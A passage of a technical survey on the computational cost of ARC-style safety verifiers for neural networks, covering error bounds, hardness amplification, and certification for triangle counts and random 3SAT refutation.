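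The same reasoning applies to a verifier that makes only a few mistakes. If V wrongly accepted at most polynomially many circuits of each size, the advice could list them for V to reject, and the hierarchy would again collapse. So unless the hierarchy collapses, a polynomial-time verifier must wrongly accept more than polynomially many circuits for infinitely many n.

Hemaspaandra and Williams survey similar limits on algorithms that solve NP-hard problems without an explanation. If such an algorithm runs in polynomial time and errs on only polynomially many instances of each length, then P = NP. Even if it errs on as many as 2^(n^ε) instances of length n, for every positive ε however small, the polynomial hierarchy collapses. (In that expression ε is just a small exponent.)

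These limits concern the number of mistakes. A small *share* of mistakes is much easier to achieve, for example by changing how the instances are written. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe a padding trick that adds a long string of ones to each instance. Adding 10,002 ones to a 100-bit instance makes it 10,102 bits long. An algorithm that rejects every string without the right padding can err on at most 2¹⁰⁰ strings, which is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰² of all strings of that length. The underlying problem is as hard as before, so a standard that specifies a tiny ε has to fix the format of the networks as well as their distribution.

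An exponentially small ε also allows many mistakes. For n = 16, an error of 2⁻ⁿ (one in 65,536) allows V to accept about 10²⁷⁹⁰² circuits that violate P. Neyman's first guess is therefore compatible with NP ≠ coNP if "exponentially small" means something like 2⁻ⁿ. An error of 2^(−n⁴) would be too small, because it allows no mistakes from n = 24 onwards.

An efficient verifier would probably have to stop well before that point because of circuits with idle wires. For n = 16, circuits whose first 16 wires do nothing make up about 10⁻⁸⁴⁵⁰ of all circuits, based on a count of the possible arrangements of wires and gates. If ARC is right that V must accept such circuits whether or not they satisfy P, ε cannot go much below that share. At n = 16 a verifier could separate the good circuits from the bad by brute force, so the figure only indicates the scale of the limit for larger circuits.

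### Exhaustive search as an upper limit

However small ε is, a verifier never needs more computation than it takes to try every input. It can ignore the explanation, run C on all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and accept if none of the outputs ends in n zeros. This method never gives a wrong answer, and it takes n³ × 2²ⁿ gate evaluations because a circuit from ARC's distribution has n³ gates.

For n = 16, that is about 18 trillion gate evaluations. At ten billion gate evaluations a second, a computer would finish in half an hour. It could reject a typical random circuit at the first violation, after about 65,536 inputs. For n = 50, checking a circuit that satisfies P would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ years.

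De Bona's bound soon becomes worse than exhaustive search. Even if V₀ takes only N steps, with N = n³, δ = 1/2 and γ = 2, the cost after m rounds is N^(2ᵐ). This exceeds N × 2²ⁿ once

(2ᵐ − 1) × 3 log₂ n > 2n

| n | Gates | Rounds that cost less than exhaustive search | Error after those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 million | 3 | 0.125% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 6 | 0.016% |
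| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 8 | 0.004% |

The method is therefore useful only down to an error of about 0.015 × (log₂ n)/n, which is far from exponentially small. Seven rounds are enough to reduce the error to 0.01%, but they become faster than exhaustive search only at n ≈ 2,100, where both take about 10¹²⁷⁶ steps. De Bona's result shows that a smaller constant ε is possible in principle if Reduction-Regularity holds, but these figures are no reason to think anyone could build such a verifier this way.

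Faster algorithms could lower the limit set by exhaustive search, but the new 3SAT algorithms have little effect here. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of variables, which is less than 4 for the formulas needed here. That doesn't make up for the variables added when a circuit is written as a 3SAT formula, which needs new variables for the outputs of the gates. For n = 16 the formula would have about 12,000 variables, while the circuit has 32 free input bits. The algorithms are also impractical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3SAT formulas with fewer than about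 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

A substantial improvement would have to reduce the exponent measured in input bits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, discuss a related hypothesis about formulas whose constraints can each involve any number of variables. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve all such formulas with n variables in 2^((1−c)n) steps, times a polynomial in the number of constraints, for any fixed c above zero. It was still open in November 2026. Any such formula can be written as a circuit, so an algorithm that checked every polynomial-size circuit that much faster than exhaustive search would refute the hypothesis.

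### The range between the limits

Resource requirements that are polynomial in 1/ε, like the time limit in Bogdanov and Trevisan's heuristic schemes, lie between these extremes. Hirsch and Itsykson call a heuristic proof system *polynomially bounded* if every theorem also has a proof of length polynomial in the theorem's size and 1/ε. They don't show that such a system exists for coNP-complete problems.

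Neyman's first guess would imply a curve of this kind, although Neyman does not say so in the comments. Suppose a verifier achieves an error of 2⁻ⁿ in polynomial time, and a user wants an error of at most ε. If 2⁻ⁿ is no larger than ε, that verifier is good enough. If it is larger, then 2ⁿ is less than 1/ε, so exhaustive search needs fewer than 1/ε² runs of the circuit. In either case, the running time is at most a polynomial in N plus about N/ε², and for large circuits it doesn't depend on ε. The exponential dependence in Neyman's second guess could arise only if the first guess were wrong.

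The difference matters even for modest targets, such as an error of 0.001%, which would suit a choice among 1,000 training runs. The table gives the increase in cost over a verifier with an error of 1%, for several possible curves. The last curve is an example of exponential growth, with the cost doubling whenever 1/ε rises by 100.

| Cost proportional to | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
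| log(1/ε) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 1/ε | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/ε² | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| 2^(0.01/ε) | 512 times | 6 × 10²⁹ times | 5 × 10³⁰⁰ times |

The logarithmic curve can't continue to arbitrarily small ε unless NP = coNP or, if each ε needs its own program, the polynomial hierarchy collapses. But neither result rules out the logarithmic curve for the values in the table. On the exponential curve, exhaustive search would end up taking less computation than the verifier for all but very large circuits. So even if ARC's conjecture is true, moving from 1% to 0.001% might take almost no extra computation, or it might leave a developer with no better method than trying every input.

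## Trading a large error for a small one through hardness amplification

De Bona's method lowers a verifier's error by checking one extra circuit made from the original. Hardness amplification, the standard technique in complexity theory, instead combines many independent instances of a problem into one large instance. Theorists mostly use it to turn a problem that is hard on a few instances into one that is hard on almost half of them. The proofs also show how to turn an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing on the large instances into one that is right about nearly all the small ones. If this worked for verifiers, a poor verifier for batches of networks would be enough to build a good verifier for single networks.

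### The XOR lemma

Let f be a yes-or-no question about an instance x, and let x₁, …, x_k be instances drawn independently. The XOR of the k answers, written f(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ f(x_k), is "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes", and a coin toss predicts it correctly half the time.

A solver for f that errs on a share ε of instances can answer the combined question by handling each instance separately. Mistakes cancel in pairs, so its final answer is right whenever it makes an even number of them, which has probability

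½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^k

For ε = 1% and k = 500, 0.98⁵⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the solver is right on 50.002% of batches.

The XOR lemma, which Andrew Yao presented in talks in the 1980s, states that no other method does much better. Suppose that every circuit with at most S gates errs on at least a share ε of instances. Then, for any a > 0, every somewhat smaller circuit is right about the XOR on at most about ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^k + a of batches. "Somewhat smaller" means S multiplied by a factor that shrinks polynomially as a and ε shrink. (The version that Bogdanov and Trevisan prove has (1 − ε)^k in place of ½(1 − 2ε)^k, which gives 50.7% instead of 50.002% in the example.)

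### Hard-core sets

Russell Impagliazzo proved that there is a single *hard-core set* H of instances on which every somewhat smaller circuit does barely better than guessing. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's account, H contains a share ε of all instances. In *Using Nondeterminism to Amplify Hardness*, Healy, Vadhan and Viola (2006) use a version for balanced questions, where half the answers are "yes", in which the share is close to 2ε. H can't be larger than that in general, because guessing on 2% of instances gives the wrong answer on about 1% of all instances.

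If H didn't exist, every sufficiently large set of instances would have a small circuit that beats guessing on it. A majority vote among well-chosen circuits of this kind would be correct on more than a 1 − ε fraction of all instances, which contradicts the assumption.

The XOR lemma follows from this. If at least one of the 500 instances lies in H, a small circuit can do little better than guess that instance's answer at random, and adding a random bit to the other answers makes the total equally likely to be odd or even. The circuit has a real advantage only if all 500 instances lie outside H, which has probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰. To make this rigorous, suppose some small circuit beats this bound. We can then fix 499 of the instances at their most favourable values and store them in the circuit, along with one bit recording whether an odd number of them have the answer "yes". The resulting circuit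 predicts f on H better than guessing, which is impossible.

### What the lemma gives in reverse

Suppose a solver gets the XOR right on 50.1% of batches of 500 instances. By the lemma, some circuit then errs on fewer than 1% of single instances. To answer an instance x, the circuit places x among 499 stored instances, runs the batch solver, and uses the stored bit to work out an answer for x. It does this for many such batches and takes a majority vote.

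According to *Hardness Amplification Proofs Require Majority* (Shaltiel and Viola, 2008), the number of runs can be as low as about log(1/ε)/a². Here a is about 0.1%, so, ignoring constant factors, the new circuit needs roughly five million runs and is roughly five million times as large as the batch solver. If the batch solver were right on only 50.01% of batches, the new circuit would need over 100 times as many runs.

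Lowering ε from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of runs, because ε appears inside a logarithm. But the batches have to be 100 times larger, because it now takes 50,000 instances to bring (1 − 2ε)^k down to 4 × 10⁻⁵ again. Reaching a smaller error therefore depends mainly on assuming that somebody has a solver for these much larger batches.

The batch solver also can't be built from the solver being improved. Applying a solver with 1% error to each of the 500 instances and combining the answers gives 50.002% accuracy on the combined question, exactly the level the batch solver must exceed. Amplification helps only if some better way exists to answer the combined question than answering its parts one at a time.

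### Asking for every answer

The *direct product* combines instances by asking for all k answers instead of their XOR. If no small circuit is right on more than 99% of instances, one would expect the chance of getting 500 answers all right to be at most about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. Drucker (2013), in *Nondeterministic Direct Product Reductions and the Success Probability of SAT Solvers*, gives the best standard form of the direct product theorem. If every circuit of size S errs on at least a fraction ε of instances, then for some k of about ln(1/a)/ε, no circuit of size around a × S/ln(1/a) gets all k answers right on more than a fraction a of batches.

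Used in reverse, hardness amplification turns a solver that gets every answer right on just 1% of batches of a few hundred instances into one with 1% error on single instances. This takes about log(1/ε)/a runs, far fewer than XOR needs. The stored instances have known answers, so the new solver can discard any run in which the batch solver gets one of them wrong. With XOR, each run returns only one bit, which the new solver can't check.

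The theorem applies only to circuits smaller than S. Drucker notes that Shaltiel showed that a circuit with k times as many gates, enough to give each instance its own circuit of size S, can succeed with probability well above (1 − ε)^k. It can do so by using most of its gates on the few instances that need them.

### Staying within NP

XOR causes a problem if the combined question must also have short proofs. A proof that exactly one of two networks has an input that makes it misbehave must include such an input for one network, which is short, and evidence that the other has none, which may not be short. If a question L is NP-complete, then the XOR of two instances of L is not in NP unless NP = coNP.

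O'Donnell avoided this by combining the answers with a *monotone* function, one where changing an individual answer from "no" to "yes" never changes the combined answer from "yes" to "no". Proving enough of the individual "yes" answers then proves the combined "yes". Explanations for individual safety claims would combine in the same way.

O'Donnell used a function called Tribes, which divides the instances into groups and outputs "yes" if every instance in at least one group is a "yes". Suppose there are 710 groups of ten and each instance is a "yes" with probability ½. A group is all "yes" with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that no group is all "yes" is (1 − 1/1,024)⁷¹⁰, or almost exactly ½. The combined question is therefore balanced, and although it covers 7,100 instances, ten short proofs are enough to establish a "yes".

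Suppose that NP contains a balanced problem on which every polynomial-size circuit errs on at least a 1/poly(n) fraction of instances of length n. O'Donnell proved that NP then contains a problem on which every such circuit errs on at least a ½ − 1/n^(½−α) fraction, for any small positive α. Without the balance assumption, the bound is ½ − 1/n^0.33. It follows that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every NP problem on a ½ + 1/n^0.33 fraction of instances, they could solve every NP problem with an error below 1/n^c, for any c. For n = 1 million, ½ + 1/n^0.33 is about 51%. The condition has to cover every NP problem because the harder problem, which combines instances of the original, is a different problem.

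O'Donnell also showed that this kind of construction can't always do better than ½ − 1/n, because a monotone function of k answers can't amplify beyond about ½ − 1/k, and an instance that lists k smaller instances is at least k bits long. Healy and colleagues get past this limit in two steps. First, they generate the k instances from a short random seed, of length about n² + log²k, so k can be far larger than the length of the combined instance. Second, they avoid having to read all k instances, which no efficient algorithm could do if k is exponentially large. A proof of "yes" can instead name one group of about log k instances whose answers are all "yes".

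The hardness that Healy and colleagues reach depends on the size s(n) of the circuits that the original problem resists. The error on the new problem is at least ½ − 1/s′(n), where s′(n) is a fixed power of s(√n). If the original resists circuits of size 2^(cn) for some c > 0, the error on the new problem is within 2^(−c′√n) of one half for some c′ > 0. The result requires a balanced problem, and they prove that methods of this general type need both the balance and short proofs.

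These theorems are about circuits, which may store different advice for every input length, including advice that nobody may know how to find. *On uniform amplification of hardness in NP* (Trevisan, 2005) covers single randomised algorithms that work for all lengths. It shows that if every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm of this kind that succeeds with probability at least ½ + 1/(log n)^α, for a certain constant α > 0, then every problem in NP has one that succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/poly(n). The starting requirement is much stricter than O'Donnell's because log n grows so slowly, with log₂ n only about 20 when n is 1 million.

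### Amplification without wrong answers

An errorless solver is useful even if it outputs "don't know" almost every time. The aim is to turn a solver that answers on a small share *a* of batches into one that outputs "don't know" on only a small share ε of single instances.

*Hardness Amplification for Errorless Heuristics* (Bogdanov and Safra, 2007) was the first paper to study this. Its method for XOR places x at a random position in a batch of other random instances whose answers are known. If the batch solver returns an answer, the method uses the known answers to recover f(x) with certainty, so it doesn't need a vote. If the solver returns "don't know", the method tries another batch.

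Watson (2013), in *Query Complexity in Errorless Hardness Amplification*, worked out how many tries this takes:

number of runs = (4/a) × ln(2/ε)

batch size ≥ (16/ε) × ln(2/a)

To see where the number of runs comes from, call an instance bad if a random batch containing it gets an answer with probability below a/4. Suppose that more than a share ε/2 of instances were bad. Nearly every large batch would then contain at least half the expected number of bad instances, so random batches would look much like batches with a bad instance deliberately placed in them. The solver would answer on fewer than a share a of random batches, which contradicts the assumption. For the remaining instances, each run succeeds with probability at least a/4, and the chance that every run fails is at most

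(1 − a/4)^((4/a) ln(2/ε)) ≤ ε/2

The two sources of silence add up to at most ε.

With a = 1%, the formulas give:

| Permitted silence ε | Runs of the batch solver | Instances in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,119 | 8,477 |
| 0.1% | 3,040 | 84,773 |
| 0.01% | 3,961 | 847,731 |

As with ordinary XOR, the number of runs grows slowly while batch size grows in proportion to 1/ε. For ε = 1%, Bogdanov and Safra's own analysis allowed smaller batches of about 1,060 instances but required about 1.2 billion runs.

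Amplifying within NP is harder in the errorless setting. If the combining function is monotone and balanced, a batch solver that gives no answer at least half the time might only ever answer "yes". A combined "yes" can never prove that the answer to an individual instance is "no", because changing that "no" to a "yes" would leave the combined answer the same. Bogdanov and Safra therefore use one combining function whose answer is almost always "no" and another whose answer is almost always "yes". Both need most batches to contain many *pivotal* instances, where changing the instance's answer would change the combined answer. Every instance is pivotal under XOR, but most batches have no pivotal instances under majority vote, since one vote rarely decides the result.

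Bogdanov and Safra show that if polynomial-size errorless circuits can answer every NP problem on about n^(−2/9) of instances, such circuits can answer every NP problem on all but 1/n^c of instances, for any c. For single randomised algorithms, the starting share has to be about (log n)^(−1/10). For n = 1 million, ignoring lower-order terms, these starting shares are 4.6% and 74%. Watson also reduced the number of runs within NP from the order of (k³/a²) log(1/ε) to (k/(ta)) log(1/ε), where k is the batch size and t is the number of pivotal instances.

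### Limits on black-box amplification

All the methods described so far are *black-box*, meaning that they run the batch solver without looking inside it and work with any solver that succeeds often enough. Shaltiel and Viola proved that a black-box method that chooses all its questions in advance needs at least about log(1/ε)/a² runs to turn an advantage a over guessing into an error of ε. *Indistinguishability by adaptive procedures with advice* (Grinberg, Shaltiel and Viola, 2018) extends this bound to methods that choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also proves a lower bound of about log(1/ε)/a for the direct product and for errorless amplification. The known methods match these bounds up to constant factors.

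The bounds differ because it takes more runs to tell a useful solver from a useless one when the solver can make errors. It takes about 1/a² tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + a from a fair one. An errorless solver that answers on a fraction a of batches proves useful the first time it answers, which takes about 1/a runs.

For ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors, the minimum number of runs is:

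| What the batch solver does | a = 1% | a = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the XOR right on a share ½ + a of batches | 46,000 | 460 million |
| Gets every answer right on a share a of batches | 460 | 46,000 |
| Gives the XOR without error on a share a, and is otherwise silent | 460 | 46,000 |

Shaltiel and Viola also proved that black-box methods with questions chosen in advance, such as the usual proofs of the XOR lemma, must be able to compute the majority of about 1/a bits. This is a serious obstacle for theorists who study circuits too simple to compute a majority. It doesn't affect a safety verifier that runs in polynomial time, because such a verifier can easily compute one.

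### Shorter batches

The bounds on the number of runs don't determine how long the combined instances have to be, and recent work on error-correcting codes has shortened those instances greatly. The answers to all 2ⁿ instances of f can be written out as one long message, and the answers to the combined problem are an encoded version of it. If a solver is right on slightly more than half the combined instances, its answers are a badly corrupted copy of the encoded message, and recovering f means decoding that copy. When nearly half the symbols are wrong, several messages may fit equally well, so a *list decoder* returns a short list of candidates.

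In *High Rate Efficient Local List Decoding from HDX*, Dikstein, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) build codes from high-dimensional expanders, which are sparse but very well connected collections of overlapping groups. Earlier methods that reached errors close to one half multiplied the length of an instance by at least a constant. With the new codes, the combined instance has only n + O(log(1/a)) bits. For 1,000-bit instances and a = 0.1%, combining 500 of them by XOR takes 500,000 bits, while the new codes take 1,000 bits plus a constant times about ten and still recover f with an error of 1%. The number of queries remains polynomial in 1/a.

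Shorter instances make it more plausible that someone could solve the combined problem, but they don't ensure that it has short proofs. Buresh-Oppenheim, Kabanets and Santhanam show in *Uniform hardness amplification in NP via monotone codes* that amplifying hardness within NP for randomised algorithms is essentially equivalent to building efficient list-decodable codes that are also monotone, which ordinary codes need not be.

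### Using amplification on a safety verifier

These theorems fit ARC's conjecture poorly because a verifier that rejects everything already has a tiny instance error. The theorems guarantee only a small total error, so the amplified solver could reject every circuit that satisfies P, which ARC does not allow. Amplification could be informative only for a distribution in which safe and unsafe networks are both fairly common, as they might be among networks trained by one procedure.

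Even then, someone would need a verifier for the combined claim. In Watson's example with a = ε = 1%, the claim would be that an odd (or even) number of 8,477 independently trained networks are safe. A verifier that examines each network separately and settles 99% of them would settle the whole batch with probability 0.99⁸⁴⁷⁷, or about 10⁻³⁷, but it needs to settle 1% of batches. Since the networks are unrelated, it is hard to see what an explanation of the combined claim could contain except an explanation for each network.

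The new verifier also has to store 2,119 batches in which the other networks' combined answer is known. These batches contain about 18 million networks, which have to come from the same distribution as the network being checked. A developer could deliberately make unsafe networks to fill the batches, but those would probably differ from networks that turned out unsafe by accident.

If someone solved these problems, explanations would reduce the computing time. Watson's theorem concerns solvers that work alone, but its argument seems to apply to an errorless verifier that reads explanations too. The explanation could name a stored batch that works, so the verifier would make one check instead of 2,119. An untrusted party could safely choose the batch, because the batch verifier never accepts a false claim. The error-prone version is harder to adapt because it takes a majority vote among answers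 that may be wrong, and whoever writes the explanations could look for misleading ones for every batch in the vote.

A similar danger arises in one of Drucker's results, which starts with a randomised circuit that answers all t questions in a batch correctly with a probability that may be as small as about e^(−c√t), for some constant c. Drucker turns this circuit into a solver for single instances. The solver uses an explanation to find a rare successful run, which it recognises by its correct answers on stored instances. A misleading explanation might instead point to an unusual run that gets the stored instances right and the new one wrong. Drucker uses random hash functions to eliminate almost all runs, so these unusual runs are unlikely to survive. For at least some instance lengths, the resulting solver is right on two thirds of instances, a large gain from such a small starting probability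 but still far from ARC's 99%.

Explanations help much more when anyone can check a proposed answer. In *How to Use Nondeterminism in Cryptography*, Ball and Crawford-Kahrl (2026) study search problems with checkable answers and algorithms that receive a few bits of outside help. Suppose such an algorithm has a one-in-a-million chance of solving all 4,200 instances in a batch. Their theorem turns it into an algorithm that has at least a 99% chance of solving a single instance, using 27 extra bits of help and eight runs. The extra bits point to lucky coin tosses. Without them, reaching the same success rate by repetition could take over 200 million runs.

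The method depends on trying several candidate answers and keeping one that passes the check. It would suit someone searching for an input that makes a network misbehave, but not someone trying to show that no such input exists.

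## Comparing with problems where the cost is known

Nobody knows how much more computation ARC's verifier needs as its permitted error shrinks, but mathematicians have worked out much of how hard certification is for two simpler problems. One is explaining why a random-looking graph has far more triangles than expected, which ARC studied before it turned to circuits. These explanations are short and easy to find. The other is certifying that a random logical formula has no solution. Such formulas can have short proofs that nobody knows how to find in a reasonable time.

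### Too many triangles

ARC's graphs have three groups of n vertices, and edges run only between different groups. In a random graph, each of the 3n² possible edges is present with probability p, which is about 1/√n. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, all joined to one another. The expected number of triangles is n³p³ = n^1.5, and the standard deviation is about 2n^0.75. For n = 10,000, p is 1% and a typical graph has three million edges and a million triangles, give or take 2,000.

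ARC calls a triangle count outrageous if it is of order n^(1.75+a) or more, for some fixed a > 0. Such a count is about n^(1+a) standard deviations above the mean. If these counts followed a normal distribution, that would be too unlikely to expect by chance in even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. For n = 10,000, chance stops being a plausible explanation at about 42 million triangles.

ARC showed that some verifier V has these properties when n is large:

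- Every graph with an outrageous count has an explanation that V accepts, of length proportional to the number of edges.
- The probability that a random graph has any such explanation tends to zero.
- V's running time is also proportional to the number of edges.

The limit on running time is essential because a verifier with more time could count the triangles. For n = 10,000, counting them takes about 100 million look-ups in a typical graph, compared with three million edges to read.

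### Why the explanation is short

We can prove this by following a hint that ARC gave for a more general version. Write the edges between each pair of groups as an n × n matrix, with 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge. The number of triangles is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the three matrices. Now subtract p from every entry, which leaves only each matrix's deviations from the average. Let s be the largest spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) among these three matrices of deviations. Multiplying out the product gives

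number of triangles ≤ n³p³ + 3n²p²s + 3nps² + ns³

In a random graph, s is almost always close to 2√(np), which is 20 for n = 10,000. The bound is then about 82 million triangles, of which the last term contributes 80 million. For general n, that term is of order n × (n^0.25)³ = n^1.75. Chance also stops being a plausible explanation for a triangle count at that order. A graph with an outrageous count must therefore have a matrix that stretches some vector much more than a random matrix would.

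The explanation is two vectors, u and v, that show this stretch. V multiplies the entries of u and v at the two ends of each edge, adds up the products, subtracts the total that an average graph would give, and accepts if the result is large enough. This takes one pass through the edges.

Suppose someone takes a random graph with n = 10,000, picks 500 vertices in each group, and joins every pair of picked vertices from different groups. This creates 125 million triangles, but the explanation only has to name the 1,500 picked vertices. Between the picked vertices in the first two groups, V finds 250,000 edges, where chance would give 2,500. The excess corresponds to a stretch of 247,500/500 = 495, far above 20.

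### What less error costs for triangles

V makes a mistake on a random graph only if one of the three matrices has an unusually large norm. By an inequality of Michel Talagrand's, the probability that a given matrix's norm exceeds its typical value by t or more is at most 4e^(−t²/4). For n = 10,000, this gives:

| V accepts a stretch above | Triangles that guarantee an explanation | Chance that a random graph has one |
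|---|---|---|
| 25 | 158 million | at most 2.3% |
| 30 | 272 million | at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 643 million | at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁴³ |

Lowering the error from 2.3% to almost nothing doesn't require more computation or longer explanations. It only requires V to use a higher threshold for surprise, so some graphs with moderately surprising counts are no longer guaranteed to have an explanation. The same tradeoff might be possible for a safety standard that certifies only networks that are safe by a wide margin.

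### Why ARC moved on to circuits

ARC thought the result was true for a relatively uninteresting reason, because the setting was not rich enough. In the proof above, a single kind of structure accounts for every outrageous count. V can also find the explanation with almost no help, by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix of deviations and its transpose. Roughly log n rounds are enough to turn the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most.

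Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with k sides, in graphs whose k groups form a ring. The number of polygons is again the trace of a product, now of k matrices.

They also extended it to permanents. To compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, one multiplies together the entries in each set of n entries that has exactly one in every row and column, then adds up the products. Computing the permanent is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. But a large permanent can have a short explanation, because the permanent is never larger than the nth power of the matrix's norm. If every entry is randomly +1 or −1, the norm is usually about 2√n. A matrix with a permanent above (3√n)ⁿ must have a norm above 3√n, and two vectors are enough to prove that it does. V can therefore confirm that the matrix has the structure behind the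 large permanent without computing the permanent. ARC still found both extensions too simple.

### Formulas with no solution

A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each clause contains three *literals*, which are variables with or without a "not". A solution makes at least one literal true in every clause. In a random formula with n variables and m clauses, the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. With a million variables and six million clauses, this is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹²¹, so the formula almost certainly has no solution, but proving that is difficult.

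Refutation algorithms try to prove that a formula has no solution, and *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) requires them to be errorless. The known certificates are also errorless. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) point out in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* that chance affects only whether a certificate exists or an algorithm can find it.

Feige, Kim and Ofek's short certificates reduce the number of clauses needed from about n^1.5 to about n^1.4. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds them when there are so few clauses.

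### What the certificate contains

Feige, Kim and Ofek's certificate works by contradiction. Suppose some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. In a random formula, each variable appears about as often with a "not" as without one, so about half of the 3m literals are true. A bound on a matrix's norm, similar to the one for triangles, shows that at least about a quarter of the clauses must have three literals with the same value. The three literals in each of these clauses must be true, since every clause has at least one true literal.

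That quarter of the clauses contains 0.75m of the 1.5m true literals. The other 0.75m clauses contain the remaining 0.75m true literals, so nearly all of these clauses have exactly one. Almost every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals, either one or three. Because the two estimates are slightly imprecise, there can be up to about √(nm) exceptions, ignoring constant factors.

The certificate then lists small sets of clauses that cannot all have an odd number of true literals. For example:

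- a or b or c
- not a or d or e
- b or d or f
- c or e or f

Each variable appears twice. Exactly one of "a" and "not a" is true, while b, c, d, e and f each contribute either zero or two true literals, so the total number of true literals is odd. But four odd numbers add up to an even number, so at least one of the four clauses must be an exception. If the certificate lists more non-overlapping sets of this kind than there can be exceptions, the formula has no solution.

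Such sets become common once they contain about ℓ = n³/m² clauses. At most m/ℓ sets of this size can avoid overlapping, and the certificate needs about √(nm) of them. This requires

m³/n³ ≥ √(nm), or m ≥ n^1.4

which is where the exponent 1.4 comes from.

### One formula, three costs

For a formula with n = 1 million variables and n^1.4 (about 251 million) clauses, ℓ is 16, ignoring constant factors, and the certificate has to list 16 million sets of 16 clauses each. It includes almost every clause once, so it is about as long as the formula. Checking it takes polynomial time, because V only has to recompute the two estimates and count the literals in each set.

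Finding a proof takes far longer with any known method. *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) studies a closely related problem in which each constraint fixes whether an odd or an even number of its literals are true. With about n^(1.5−δ/2) constraints, its algorithm takes time exp(n^δ), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) treats this trade-off as known for a broad class of constraint problems that includes 3SAT.

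For n^1.4 clauses, δ is 0.2 and n^δ is again about 16. In general, n^δ equals n³/m², the size of the contradictory sets, so fewer clauses mean larger contradictions and a slower search. The logarithmic factors make a big difference. Although e¹⁶ is only about nine million, the algorithm uses sum-of-squares, which must handle roughly nʳ quantities to run for r rounds. If it needs about n^δ rounds, it takes closer to 10⁹⁵ steps. The table applies the same rough estimate to other formulas with a million variables.

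| Clauses | Size of contradictory sets | Steps to find a proof | Short certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (n^1.5) | a few clauses | polynomial | exists |
| 501 million (n^1.45) | 4 | 10²⁴ | exists |
| 251 million (n^1.4) | 16 | 10⁹⁵ | exists |
| 63 million (n^1.3) | 251 | 10¹⁵⁰⁷ | not known to exist |

Trying every assignment would take about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ steps, so even the last row is an enormous improvement, though still impractical. The number of clauses plays a similar part here to the number of triangles in ARC's graphs, because in both problems a wider margin reduces the computation needed for certification. More clauses make the absence of a solution less surprising and easier to prove, whereas a more extreme triangle count is more surprising but also easier to explain.

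Short certificates may exist for much sparser formulas than anyone has proved. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses a non-rigorous method from physics to predict that certificates of Feige, Kim and Ofek's type exist whenever a large formula has more than 19 clauses per variable. According to the paper, these certificates are probably very difficult to construct.

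### The language of the proof

Proof length also depends on which kinds of reasoning the verifier accepts. *Resolution* is a simple proof system with one rule, which combines a clause containing a variable and a clause containing its negation into a new clause without that variable. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) notes that resolution proofs for random 3SAT need exponential length when there are at most n^(1.5−ε) clauses, for any fixed ε > 0. With n^1.4 clauses, the same formulas have polynomial-length proofs in a stronger system whose formulas can express counting, because that system can express Feige, Kim and Ofek's argument.

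Someone who tried only resolution could wrongly conclude that these formulas have no short proofs. People might make the same mistake with tools that verify neural networks by splitting the problem into cases, since a short argument of another kind may exist even when the tree of cases is huge.

The results also hold for some formulas that are only partly random. Li and colleagues list results for *semi-random* formulas, where an adversary chooses the variables in each clause and the "nots" are placed at random. Polynomial-time refutation still works at about n^1.5 clauses. In the *smoothed* model, an adversary writes the whole formula, and then a small, fixed share of the "nots" is changed at random. Short certificates still exist at about n^1.4 clauses. This is encouraging for verifiers because trained networks are not random, but nobody has shown that small random changes to a network's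 weights would have a similar effect.

### Whether the gap is real

*Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) describes finding refutations at n^1.4 clauses in polynomial time as, to some extent, the field's frontier open problem. The gap remained in autumn 2026. Li and colleagues list the same two exponents in September, and Chan and Xu (2026) write in October, in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, that polynomial-time *strong* refutation is known only from about n^1.5 clauses. A strong refutation proves that every assignment violates at least some fixed share of the clauses. No algorithm seems to have closed the gap by early December, though one could have been missed.

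The best evidence that the gap is real comes from sum-of-squares algorithms, which include the strongest known methods. Li and colleagues cite a proof that these algorithms need about n^1.5 constraints to refute the related odd-or-even problem in polynomial time. They note that this does not rule out other polynomial-time algorithms. *Certifiable Near-Optimality* (2026) accordingly calls the understanding of random constraint problems near-complete but conjectured.

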